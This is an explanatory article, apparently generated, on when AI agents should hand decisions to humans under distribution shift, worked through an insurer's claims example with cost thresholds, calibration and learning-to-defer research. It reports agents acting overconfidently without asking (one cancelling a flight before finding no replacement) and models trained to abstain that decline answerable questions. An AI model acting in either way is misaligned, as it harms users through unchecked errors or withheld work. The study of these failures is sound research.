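# Deferral by AI agents under distribution shift: when handing control back to humans stops helping

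## What deferral is, and two ways it can become useless

There is no settled definition of an AI agent, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a usable one, an AI system with tools that let it act. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model, and they may edit files, run code, send messages or pay out money as well as answer questions. An agent defers when it passes a decision to a human instead of making it itself. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) calls this escalation and points out that the choice arises far more often than the visible hand-overs suggest, because every time an agent makes a tool call or commits a change, it has in effect chosen not to ask.

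The case for building deferral into an agent is that its mistakes have direct effects. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but if an agent sends a wrong payment, someone has to recover the money, and if it deletes a record, the record may be lost permanently.

Deferral is one form of abstention, the wider term for declining to give an answer or take an action. In research on question-answering, which Wen, Yao and colleagues surveyed in *Know Your Limits* (2024), abstention means that the model refuses to answer, without passing the question to anyone else. The advantage of deferral over refusal is that someone still makes the decision, but this takes up a person's time.

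A clarifying question differs from deferral because the agent keeps the decision. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus". The agent does not know which Sarah, how much or why, so it should ask for those details and then make the payment itself. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, has separate commands for asking a question and for deferring. In one of its scenarios, a support agent finds that a customer has two open orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent sends a short question with fixed options and a default in case nobody replies in time, then finishes the job. In another, an agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining, and the coordinating software escalates the case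 to a suitable person.

The right response to uncertainty depends on its source. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent ask a question when the request is ambiguous, since only the user knows what they meant, and look up the answer or defer when it lacks a fact. Asking users for facts they may not know tries their patience without resolving the uncertainty.

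In practice, the distinction between deferral and other stops is not always clear. Anthropic had its model Claude classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops work. In 35% of stops the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Both hand over a decision. Stops to clarify a vague request (13%) or obtain missing credentials (12%) do not. Anyone comparing published rates therefore has to check what they count. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counts both refusals and clarifying questions as abstention.

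### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

We use one invented example throughout. An insurer uses an agent to settle 1,000 motor claims a day. The agent gives each proposed settlement a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the settlement is right. When the claims are ordinary, meaning similar to those in its training data, its confidence is 99% for 800 of them, 95% for 150 and 60% for the other 50, and these figures are accurate.

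Suppose the insurer tells the agent to defer whenever its confidence is below a threshold of 90%. The right threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. At 90%, the agent sends the 50 doubtful claims to a human and settles the other 950. Its deferral rate, the share of decisions it hands to a human, is therefore 5%, and its coverage, the share it makes itself, is 95%. Among the claims it settles, we expect 8 errors from the first group and 7.5 from the second, so its selective risk, the error rate among the decisions it makes itself, is 15.5 in 950, or 1.6%. If it had settled every claim, its error rate would have been 3.55%. Deferring 5% of claims more than halves the agent's error rate because those are the claims it is most likely to get wrong.

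The formal version comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions: f, which produces an answer, and g, which equals 1 if the answer stands and 0 if the system should output "don't know". Coverage is the expected value of g(x) over the inputs x, which is the share of inputs the system answers. Selective risk is the expected value of loss times g(x), divided by coverage. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on the inputs the system answers.

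A designer can lower risk by lowering coverage. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a maximum error rate of 1%, and their classifier answered 78.6% of the test images. When they allowed 5%, it answered 96%. Their method can guarantee the error limit with a probability of at least 99.9%, but only if future images come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold.

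A deferral rate also depends on whether it is measured per decision or per task. A motor claim is one decision, but a coding agent may make fifty during a task. If it deferred 2% of them independently, about 64% of its tasks would stop at least once for a human.

Deferral here depends on the agent's confidence figures. They are calibrated if stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that 90% of the decisions held at 90% confidence are right. The insurer's agent is calibrated on ordinary claims by construction. But Lin and colleagues observe that a predictor which always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the bad predictions. An agent that attached 96.45% to every ordinary claim would be calibrated, but the insurer couldn't tell which 50 to send to a human.

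### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent saw in training and those it meets in use. The term covers several kinds of events, which affect deferral to different degrees.

In what is usually called covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) mention lung scans: a system trained on scans from before 2019 may miss damage from COVID-19 because its training data contained none. Abstention is the natural remedy, and they argue that it is necessary. If the training data sit at a single point, no learner can guarantee few errors on arbitrary other points unless it may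 abstain on some of them.

The other kind of shift is concept shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a change in the relation between an input and its correct label. A change in the law has this effect. Goldwasser and colleagues exclude concept shift from their theory, which assumes that the correct answer for each input is fixed. It seems to be the worse kind for deferral, because the input may be as familiar as ever and give the agent no reason to lower its confidence.

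Label shift falls somewhere between these. The proportions of outcomes change, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. If fraud became three times as common, fraudulent claims would look the same as last year's, but any given suspicious claim would be more likely to be fraudulent.

The remaining kind of shift, which affects only systems that act, is a change in the consequences of actions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a shift in transition dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome than before. In their example, obstacles move one cell at every step. The scene changes constantly, but the dynamics stay the same because the obstacles follow a fixed rule. If the obstacles start moving two cells at every step, or at random,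 the dynamics have shifted.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how changes of this sort affect agents that work through a computer's command line. They kept each task and its success test the same but altered something a working solution had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. On one set of 140 paired tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average over seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The researchers kept only alterations that broke a known solution, so these figures reflect harsh shift rather than everyday drift. They also kept only tasks that a capable model could still complete, so the drop did not occur because the tasks had become impossible. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant. They had no human to turn to, so the results fairly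 illustrate the failures that deferral is supposed to prevent.

Shift also does more damage to an agent than to a classifier. When an image classifier misreads one photograph, the error doesn't affect how it reads the next. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes shifts that cascade, as when an agent misreads a request, picks the wrong tools, and compounds the error in later steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two further difficulties: an agent's own actions can alter its surroundings, and outside tools change over time.

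Two shifts can mask each other. In a second example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent with an accurate camera begins 70% of its runs on the left. Later it begins only 30% of them there, but by then the camera image is mirrored, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. Until it moves, a confidence estimate based on its observations cannot detect that anything has changed.

### The claims agent after a flood

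Now the insurer moves its agent to flood claims, again 1,000 a day. The agent still reports the same three levels of confidence, but at each level, both the number of claims and the agent's accuracy have changed.

| Stated confidence | Ordinary claims per day | Share right | Flood claims per day | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 99% | 300 | 97% |
| 95% | 150 | 95% | 300 | 80% |
| 60% | 50 | 60% | 400 | 50% |

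Any of the shifts above could produce numbers like these. The photographs show silt and waterlines where they used to show dents. The insurer may have decided that a car with water above the seats is a write-off, so the correct decision on the same file is now a payout instead of a repair. Or the agent may book a car into a garage that used to finish in a week but is now full, and the wiring corrodes while the car waits.

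With the threshold still at 90%, the agent defers 400 claims a day instead of 50, so its confidence partly reflects that flood claims are harder. But 69 errors are now expected among the 600 claims it settles itself, which raises the selective risk from 1.6% to 11.5%. Of those 69 errors, 60 come from claims to which the agent assigned 95% confidence.

### How deferral fails

One way deferral can become useless is for the agent to defer so much that it saves no labour. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a system can guarantee zero errors by rejecting everything, but DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent which always escalates never reduces the workload it was meant to take over. The insurer could respond to the flood errors by raising the threshold to, say, 97%. The agent would then hand over 700 of 1,000 claims, and the 300 it kept would still have an error rate of 3%, nearly double the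 old figure. If checking a proposed settlement takes about as long as working one out, the agent would save almost no work on those 700. *CHAP* treats a high abstention rate as a warning to the operator of possible missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base, unclear policies or badly set limits.

The other failure is worse because it reduces safety as well as wasting money. Deferral protects people only if the reviewer who receives the decision examines it properly. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of a self-driving network that alerts the driver, "hopefully not sleeping at that time", to take over. Frequent requests can make a reviewer similarly inattentive. This shows up in the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops when shown them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the catch rate was about 17%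 early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A falling catch rate affects every request, including the few that matter. Past some point, an extra request may therefore reduce safety, because making the reviewer less attentive does more harm than showing one more doubtful case does good.

Both failures come from asking too much. An agent can also stay confident and never ask, and much current practice encourages this. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term compliance bias for the incentive to proceed without justification. They trace it partly to scoring, since some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card. DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and test condition they examined.

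Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel a traveller's flight, find that no suitable replacement existed, and only then report the problem. Their benchmark pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a near-identical one that it should not, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. As of spring 2026, the best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and how well a model completed tasks only weakly predicted how well it held back.

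An agent can defer too much and too little on the same day. At a 90% confidence threshold, the insurer's agent hands over 400 flood claims. It had already reached the right settlement on 200 of them, so a human will spend time confirming those. The 60 wrong settlements that it made with 95% confidence go out without anyone checking them.

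## The rule that decides when to hand over

The insurer's 90% threshold comes from what it pays for a person to review a claim and what it loses when the agent settles one wrongly. The method for turning such costs into a threshold dates from the 1950s, when banks began to read documents by machine. Griffin, King and Tunis (1963), in *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*, describe an early system, ERMA, which passed magnetised characters under a reading head and compared each signal with the ideal signals for ten digits and four symbols. If the best match beat every other by a fixed factor, the machine accepted it. Otherwise it reported the character as unidentified. A stricter factor meant fewer misreadings but more unidentified characters, so someone had to choose the factor.

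Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. As Griffin and colleagues summarise it, Chow assigned a loss to a correct reading, a misreading and a failure to read. The system with the lowest average loss then picks, for each signal, the option with the lowest expected loss.

### From two costs to a threshold

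The same reasoning works for an agent. Let p be the probability that its decision is right, c_l the cost of a review (l for labour) and c_w the cost of a wrong decision. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it defers to a reviewer who always gets the answer right, the cost is c_l. Deferring is therefore cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is accurate.

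Suppose a review costs the insurer 1 unit and a wrong settlement costs 10, counting overpayments, complaints and rework. The threshold for deferring is then 1 − 1/10, or 90%. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it would be 50% if a wrong settlement cost twice as much as a review, and 99% if it cost a hundred times as much. If an error costs no more than a review, the agent should never defer.

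Chow's scheme also allows a correct decision to have a benefit, entered as a negative cost. If customers value same-day payment, and each correct automatic settlement is worth half a unit to the insurer, the threshold falls from 90% to about 86%. The cost of an error can differ from claim to claim. A wrong decision on a scratched door might cost 3 units and one on a written-off van 50, which gives thresholds of 67% and 98%. Using a single threshold for all claims therefore sends too many scratched doors to the reviewer and too few written-off vans.

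The rule depends on an accurate p. DiSorbo and Ju also analyze what happens when the agent's confidence is too high or too low by a constant amount. If an agent with a 90% threshold overstates its chances by 5 points, it acts whenever its true chance is at least 85%. They prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. How fast it rises depends on how many decisions fall near the threshold. If decisions are spread evenly there, the extra cost grows with the square of the bias, so a small bias adds little, but doubling it quadruples the extra cost. The insurer has no ordinary claims between 60% and 95%, so it could put its threshold almost anywhere in that gap and send the same 50 claims to review.

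An agent won't necessarily follow this rule unprompted. When language models decide for themselves when to escalate, their thresholds vary widely between models.

### The break-even test

With these costs, the insurer can compare its options for 1,000 ordinary claims.

| Policy | Claims reviewed | Errors nobody reviews | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 1,000 | 0 | none settled by agent | 1,000 |
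| Defer below 97% | 200 | 8 | 1.0% | 280 |
| Defer below 90% | 50 | 15.5 | 1.6% | 205 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 35.5 | 3.55% | 355 |

At the 90% threshold, the insurer pays 50 for reviews and 155 for errors, a total of 205. Raising the threshold to 97% would save 75 by preventing another 7.5 errors, but it would take 150 more reviews. The safest policy in the table is by far the most expensive, because the reviewer would spend most of the day on claims that the agent had already got right.

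A simple test shows whether deferral is worth having at all. Write φ for coverage and R for selective risk. The average cost per claim is (1 − φ) × c_l for the claims that go to review, plus φ × R × c_w for the errors among the rest. Reviewing everything costs c_l per claim. The difference between the two is φ × (R × c_w − c_l), which is negative only if

R < c_l/c_w.

Coverage affects how much deferral saves, but not whether it saves anything. For the insurer, deferral beats reviewing everything as long as the agent gets fewer than 10% of its own settlements wrong, and it actually gets 1.6% wrong. This test assumes a perfect reviewer, but tired reviewers will miss some errors.

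Deferral similarly beats reviewing nothing if the error rate among the *deferred* claims is above c_l/c_w. The agent would have got 20 of the 50 deferred claims wrong, a rate of 40%. Reviewing them takes 50 units of work and prevents 200 units of loss, so the total cost falls by 150, from 355 to 205.

A calibrated agent that follows the cost rule can't fail the break-even test, apart from chance variation in a small batch. Each claim it keeps has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, so the average over those claims can't exceed 10%. If the insurer finds a selective risk above 10% that chance doesn't explain, either the confidence figures are wrong or someone set the threshold for different costs.

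To find this out, though, the insurer has to check some of the claims that the agent settled alone. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that in an optimum system the error rate can be calculated directly from the reject function, which gives the share of cases rejected at each threshold. The table's 15.5 errors come from a calculation of this kind. It requires no checked claims, but it assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, so the estimate would be too low for an overconfident agent.

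### The risk–coverage curve

If the insurer tries every threshold and plots selective risk against coverage, it gets a risk–coverage curve. For ordinary claims, the curve is flat at 1% until coverage reaches 80%, climbs to 1.6% at 95%, and rises steeply to 3.55% at full coverage. A little deferral reduces selective risk most where the curve is steep. The agent that gives every claim a confidence of 96.45% would have a flat line at 3.55%.

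Researchers often compare systems by the area under this curve, where a smaller area is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the area as the selective risk one would expect if every level of coverage were equally likely. The insurer's agent has an area of about 1.1%, compared with 3.55% for the agent with uniform confidence. In practice, researchers measure risk at a limited set of thresholds and estimate the area by joining the points, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes for a system that checks scientific claims.

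*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area, as a summary, gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At low coverage the system answers only a few cases, so one error among them produces a high selective risk, and the same error counts again at every higher coverage. Among 1,000 claims ranked by confidence, an error on the top claim adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error on the claim ranked 500th. Traub and colleagues divide the number of undetected errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases, which cuts that ratio to two. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six data sets, this change substantially altered the rankings on five.

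Their measure also suits the insurer better, because a wrong settlement costs 10 however confident the agent was. At the 90% threshold, undetected errors make up 1.55% of all claims. At 10 each, they add 0.155 to the average cost of a claim, and the 5% of claims that are deferred add 0.05. The total is 0.205 per claim, or the 205 per 1,000 claims shown in the table. Selective risk is still the right figure for someone deciding how far to trust a settlement the agent has already made.

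Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that anyone could put sensible figures on the costs of disengaging an autopilot. A designer can instead fix a maximum selective risk and defer as little as possible, or fix the coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both of these approaches and the cost-based one lead to the same kind of rule: accept a case if its expected loss is below some threshold, reject it if the loss is above, and choose at random, with a set probability, if the loss equals the threshold.

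The random choice matters when many cases share the same confidence. If the insurer's reviewer has time for only 20 claims a day, the agent should pick those 20 at random from the 50 claims on which its confidence is 60%. Its selective risk would then be 2.8%.

A limit on selective risk implies a cost per error, even if the insurer never states one. Suppose the insurer requires a selective risk of at most 1.2%. To meet this with the fewest reviews, the agent keeps its 800 most confident claims and about 42 of the 150 at 95% confidence. That puts the threshold at 95%, which minimizes total cost only if an error costs as much as 20 reviews. If the insurer believes an error costs as much as 10 reviews, its target is too strict.

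The three approaches also react differently when the work changes. An agent with fixed costs keeps its threshold and may send the reviewer many more cases. With fixed coverage, the reviewer's workload stays the same but errors increase. Any curve therefore describes one agent on one mix of cases. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note that most earlier methods assume that cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the training data. They instead define coverage and selective risk on the shifted cases.

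### Guaranteeing a maximum error rate

The insurer usually has to estimate its curve from a sample of checked claims, and a threshold may look safe on that sample only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by adding a safety margin to each estimate. Their method starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk and a sample with known answers. It sorts the sample by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It then counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given that count.

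The calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a certain number of errors in a certain number of independent cases. If the method accepts n cases and finds k errors, the upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

P(k or fewer errors in n cases, if the true error rate is b) = δ/s.

Here δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, which Geifman and El-Yaniv set at 0.1%, and s is the number of thresholds the search will try. The method divides δ by s because each additional threshold tried is another chance for one to pass by luck. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to accept more cases; otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 needs 13 steps.

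The error rate the insurer can guarantee depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose it has 1,000 checked claims, and at the 90% threshold the agent keeps 950 of them and gets 15 of those wrong. The observed error rate is 1.6%, but the insurer could guarantee only a rate below about 3.7%. With 10,000 checked claims and similar proportions, it could guarantee a rate below about 2.2%.

Keeping the guarantee also means handing over more cases when the task is harder. On CIFAR-10, where the network's error rate was about 6.5% with no abstention, Geifman and El-Yaniv could enforce a 2% limit and still answer 85% of the test images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, they could answer only 21% at the same limit. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the better of their two networks answered 26% of images at a 2% limit and 65% at a 10% limit. Newer classifiers would do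 better, but an agent held to a fixed error limit still has to hand over more decisions when its accuracy drops, and a useful assistant can end up handing over three in four.

The guarantee requires future cases to resemble the sample, but the method doesn't check whether they do. A sample of ordinary claims, however large, doesn't support a guarantee about flood claims. Even without a shift, the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted cases. The insurer's overall selective risk of 1.6% includes 150 claims a day with an error rate of 5%, and the lower error rate on the other 800 doesn't help a customer whose claim is in that group.

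*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of abstention ambiguity rejection, because the system declines cases it is likely to get wrong. The paper distinguishes it from novelty rejection, in which a system declines cases that differ greatly from its training data. An agent with only a confidence threshold doesn't check for novelty separately, so it passes an unfamiliar case to the reviewer only if the case also lowers its confidence.

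### When the reviewer may be wrong

So far a review has had a fixed cost and has always produced the right answer. In reality the reviewer is wrong about some cases too, and often about particular kinds. Let h be the probability that the reviewer gets a given case right. A review then costs c_l plus (1 − h) × c_w, and the agent should defer only if

h − p > c_l/c_w.

The reviewer must be more likely to be right than the agent, by enough to justify the cost of the review. For the insurer, the gap has to be more than 10 points, so the agent should hand over a claim it is 60% confident about only if the reviewer would get it right more than 70% of the time. If a type of claim is equally hard for both, for instance because the damage is hidden, a review adds cost without improving the decision.

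Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the name "learning to defer" for methods that take the human's errors into account. They prove that the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for rejection, is a special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the same on every example. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A plain confidence threshold would send those patients to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence.

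Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the deferral rule together. They add one extra output, "defer", to the network's possible answers. Training rewards the network for choosing the correct label on every example, and also for deferring on examples that the human got right. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model. The basic version has no penalty for using the human's time, although they note that one can be added.

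Training both parts together is meant to make a limited model use its capacity where the human is weak. In one simulation, the data came from two groups, the human was an expert on one of them, and the model could separate categories only with a straight boundary. A model trained to fit both groups, ignoring the human, fitted neither well. The joint method concentrated on the group the human found hard. Its accuracy averaged 6.4 points higher across 200 trials than that of a method that trained the two parts separately and compared their confidence. The advantage was smaller on real data, and the two methods performed about equally well in a test on offensive tweets.

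In a test that treated human labour as free, Mozannar and Sontag used real human labels to simulate a typical annotator of CIFAR-10 images, who was right 95.2% of the time.

| Method | Images deferred | Accuracy of model and human together |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 48% | 96.3% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 21% | 95.1% |

Joint training makes 12 fewer errors per 1,000 images than the other method, but the human has to label another 278 images, or about 23 for each error avoided. At the insurer's ratio, where one error costs as much as 10 reviews, the less accurate method would be cheaper. That method roughly matched the human's own accuracy while sending the human a fifth of the work.

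Combining a model with a human can also have effects that checking each separately would not reveal. In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated human who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system decided when to defer by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 0.45.

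Learning to defer also needs data that many organisations lack. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) explains that the standard approach requires examples of the human's own decisions. It adds that a later training method, by Verma and Nalisnick, gives better estimates of the human's chance of being right, and the cost rule needs an actual probability for h. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people could replace records of one reviewer, since people tend to make similar mistakes. None of this makes the rule safer under distribution shift. A reviewer who has handled thousands of dented doors may never have assessed a flooded engine, so h can be as wrong as p.

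### Fifty steps instead of one

If an agent defers at each step with probability d, independently of the other steps, it finishes an n-step task without asking for help with probability (1 − d)^n. An agent that defers on 2% of its steps therefore finishes only 36% of 50-step tasks without asking.

| Deferral rate per step | 10-step tasks finished without asking | 50-step tasks | 200-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
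| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

The agent could defer on only about one step in 500 if it had to finish nine in ten 50-step tasks alone. Whether the interruptions matter depends on what the human hoped to save. If the agent defers on 2% of steps, a 50-step task brings one question on average, which may take a minute to answer. But someone has to be available to answer it, and the agent may be unable to continue until they do. A person who leaves the agent running overnight will find most of the tasks unfinished in the morning.

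Independence is a strong assumption. With the same 2% deferral rate per step, an agent could finish 98% of tasks without asking, if it deferred at every step of one task in fifty, or none, if it asked exactly one question in every task. Real requests probably cluster in the harder tasks, in which case the 36% is too low. You therefore can't infer much from a published deferral rate per step about how often people will have to step in, unless it comes with a rate per task.

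Errors accumulate in the same way. If an agent acted alone at all 50 steps, with the insurer's selective risk of 1.6% at each, it would get every step right in only 44% of tasks. A risk that was excellent for separate claims is therefore poor for a long task if any single mistake ruins the result. Deferring more often would lower the risk but interrupt even more tasks.

The cost rule also becomes harder to apply, because the cost of a wrong step depends on what happens later. In 1963, Griffin and colleagues listed among the limits of Chow's analysis that fixed costs are not always realistic and that successive characters may depend on one another, as in an account number with a built-in check. A misread digit does less harm if the check exposes it. Likewise, a coding agent's mistake does little harm if a test catches it a minute later. Suppose an undetected error costs as much as 10 reviews,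 but tests catch 80% of errors, and repairing a caught error costs only as much as one review. The expected cost of an error then falls to 2.8 reviews, and the threshold falls from 90% to 64%. But later tests can't reduce the cost of deleting the only copy of a file. If that mistake costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure.

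## How confidence estimates fail far from the training data

The cost rule starts from p, the probability that the agent's decision is right. Nobody can observe p directly, so a designer needs a proxy. The usual proxies all come from models trained on past cases, and each can stay high on a case unlike any in the training data.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest confidence estimate is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any of its categories. These probabilities must add up to one, so a network trained only on the ten digits has to divide the full probability among them even if the picture shows something else. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them pictures of letters. Most of the methods they tested produced confident answers.

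A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, so its output probability measures how predictable a piece of text is. A command that writes to a folder may be highly predictable and still fail because someone has since made the folder read-only. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that training can even reverse the expected link between certainty and success. After reinforcement learning on recorded runs, a small agent became much more certain of its word choices, and in a text game and a simulated web shop it was more certain in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

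A designer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is possible even when the model's maker keeps the output probabilities private, so studies of current agents rely on it heavily. But the number is generated text like the rest of the model's output, and unless someone has trained the model against real outcomes, it has little connection to them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a further bias, which is that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to instead of criticising it.

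A third option is to run the same case several times and measure how often the answers agree. This can reveal random errors, but not a mistake that every run makes. If the insurer has changed its rule on cars with water above the seats, all the runs may apply the old rule. Agreement can still be more reliable than output probabilities. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method based on agreement had a calibration error (defined below) of 0.08 on maths problems in unfamiliar languages, compared with 0.14 for output probabilities. However, the extra runs require more computation, and an agent can't repeat an action such as sending a payment just to compare the results.

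Consulting different models doesn't necessarily make confidence estimates more reliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies predict whether coding agents would succeed at a task. Before the agents started work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

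Finally, a designer can train a separate program to predict whether the agent is right. This predictor can use clues the agent's confidence leaves out, such as document length, but it is also trained on past cases. If short claim files were easy last year, it may give a short flood file a high score. Hathidara built a predictor that used only how far a run had got and how much text the agent had written. In two of three environments, it separated successes from failures at least as well as the agent's trained confidence did. A predictor that relies on such clues can stop working as soon as the tasks change.

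### Wrong level and wrong order

The usual summary of how far confidence departs from accuracy is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the decisions into groups by stated confidence. In each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of decisions that were right. Then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

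where n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. For the insurer's flood claims, the three groups give 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.091. For ordinary claims the figure is zero.

With the old 90% threshold, the agent's selective risk on flood claims is 11.5%, above the 10% break-even point. Its 69 errors among 600 settlements cost the insurer 690 and the 400 reviews cost 400, for a total of 1,090. Having a person review every claim would cost 1,000, so the insurer would save 90 by not using the agent.

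The insurer could easily miss this. The rise in the deferral rate from 5% to 40% looks like a sensible response to harder work, and the agent's confidence figures imply only 18 errors among the 600 settlements, a selective risk of 3% and a total cost of 580. The settlements actually contain 51 more errors, which go unnoticed because nobody checks those claims.

In this case the confidence scores are at the wrong level, but they still rank the claims usefully. The agent is right more often on claims at 99% than on claims at 95%, and more often on those than on claims at 60%. If the insurer moves the threshold to 97%, the agent hands over 700 claims and makes 9 errors on the rest, for a total cost of 790. Deferral is worthwhile again, although it saves far less than it did on ordinary claims.

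Suppose the same 269 wrong proposals were instead spread evenly, so that the agent was right 73.1% of the time at every level of confidence. Each claim it handled itself would cost 2.69 on average, against 1 for a review, so deferring every claim would cost the least. The total would be 2,014 with the threshold at 90% and 1,507 with it at 97%. Reporting 73.1% confidence on every claim would reduce the calibration error to zero without making the agent any more useful.

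Researchers therefore measure order separately, usually with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. The insurer's agent scores 0.84 on ordinary claims, 0.77 on flood claims and 0.5 in the version with evenly spread errors. Rescaling the confidence figures doesn't change the score as long as it keeps their order.

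When familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together, confidence estimates that are too high for the unfamiliar ones can also rank the cases in the wrong order. Suppose half of the day's 1,000 claims are ordinary and half are flood claims. Decisions made at 95% confidence may be right 95% of the time on ordinary claims but only 80% of the time on flood claims, and the confidence estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

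| Threshold | Total cost for 500 ordinary and 500 flood claims |
|---|---|
| 90% for all claims | 648 |
| 97% for all claims | 535 |
| 90% for ordinary claims, 97% for flood claims | 498 |

No single threshold matches the last row. To catch the doubtful flood claims, the insurer also has to review 75 ordinary claims that the agent would almost always have settled correctly.

### When confidence is too low

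Shift can push confidence down as well as up. Suppose the insurer introduces a new claim form. The agent's decisions on ordinary claims stay as good as before, but its confidence drops by 10 points on every claim. The 800 claims that were at 99% fall to 89%, just under the threshold, so the agent hands over all 1,000 claims. The cost rises from 205 to 1,000, and the reviewer spends the day confirming about 964 correct proposals. Lowering the threshold to 80% would restore the original split exactly, because the claims still rank in the same order of confidence.

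The calibration error here is 0.10, close to the 0.091 for flood claims, although one fault leaves errors unchecked and the other causes needless reviews. An insurer that knew only the calibration error couldn't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold. It would probably notice the needless reviews sooner, since reviewers can report that they are approving nearly everything. Errors in claims the agent settles alone may surface only when customers complain.

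*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A single confidence threshold for deferral would then send the reviewer too many easy cases and too few hard ones.

Training a model to abstain can also produce many needless requests for human help. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that other researchers had trained to abstain when the documents supplied did not support an answer. After this training, the smaller model's share of correct answers fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 50.3% to 52.2%. Other models correctly answered many of the questions it declined. Sending those questions to a person would have added work with almost no reduction in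 selective risk.

### Early tests on images and text

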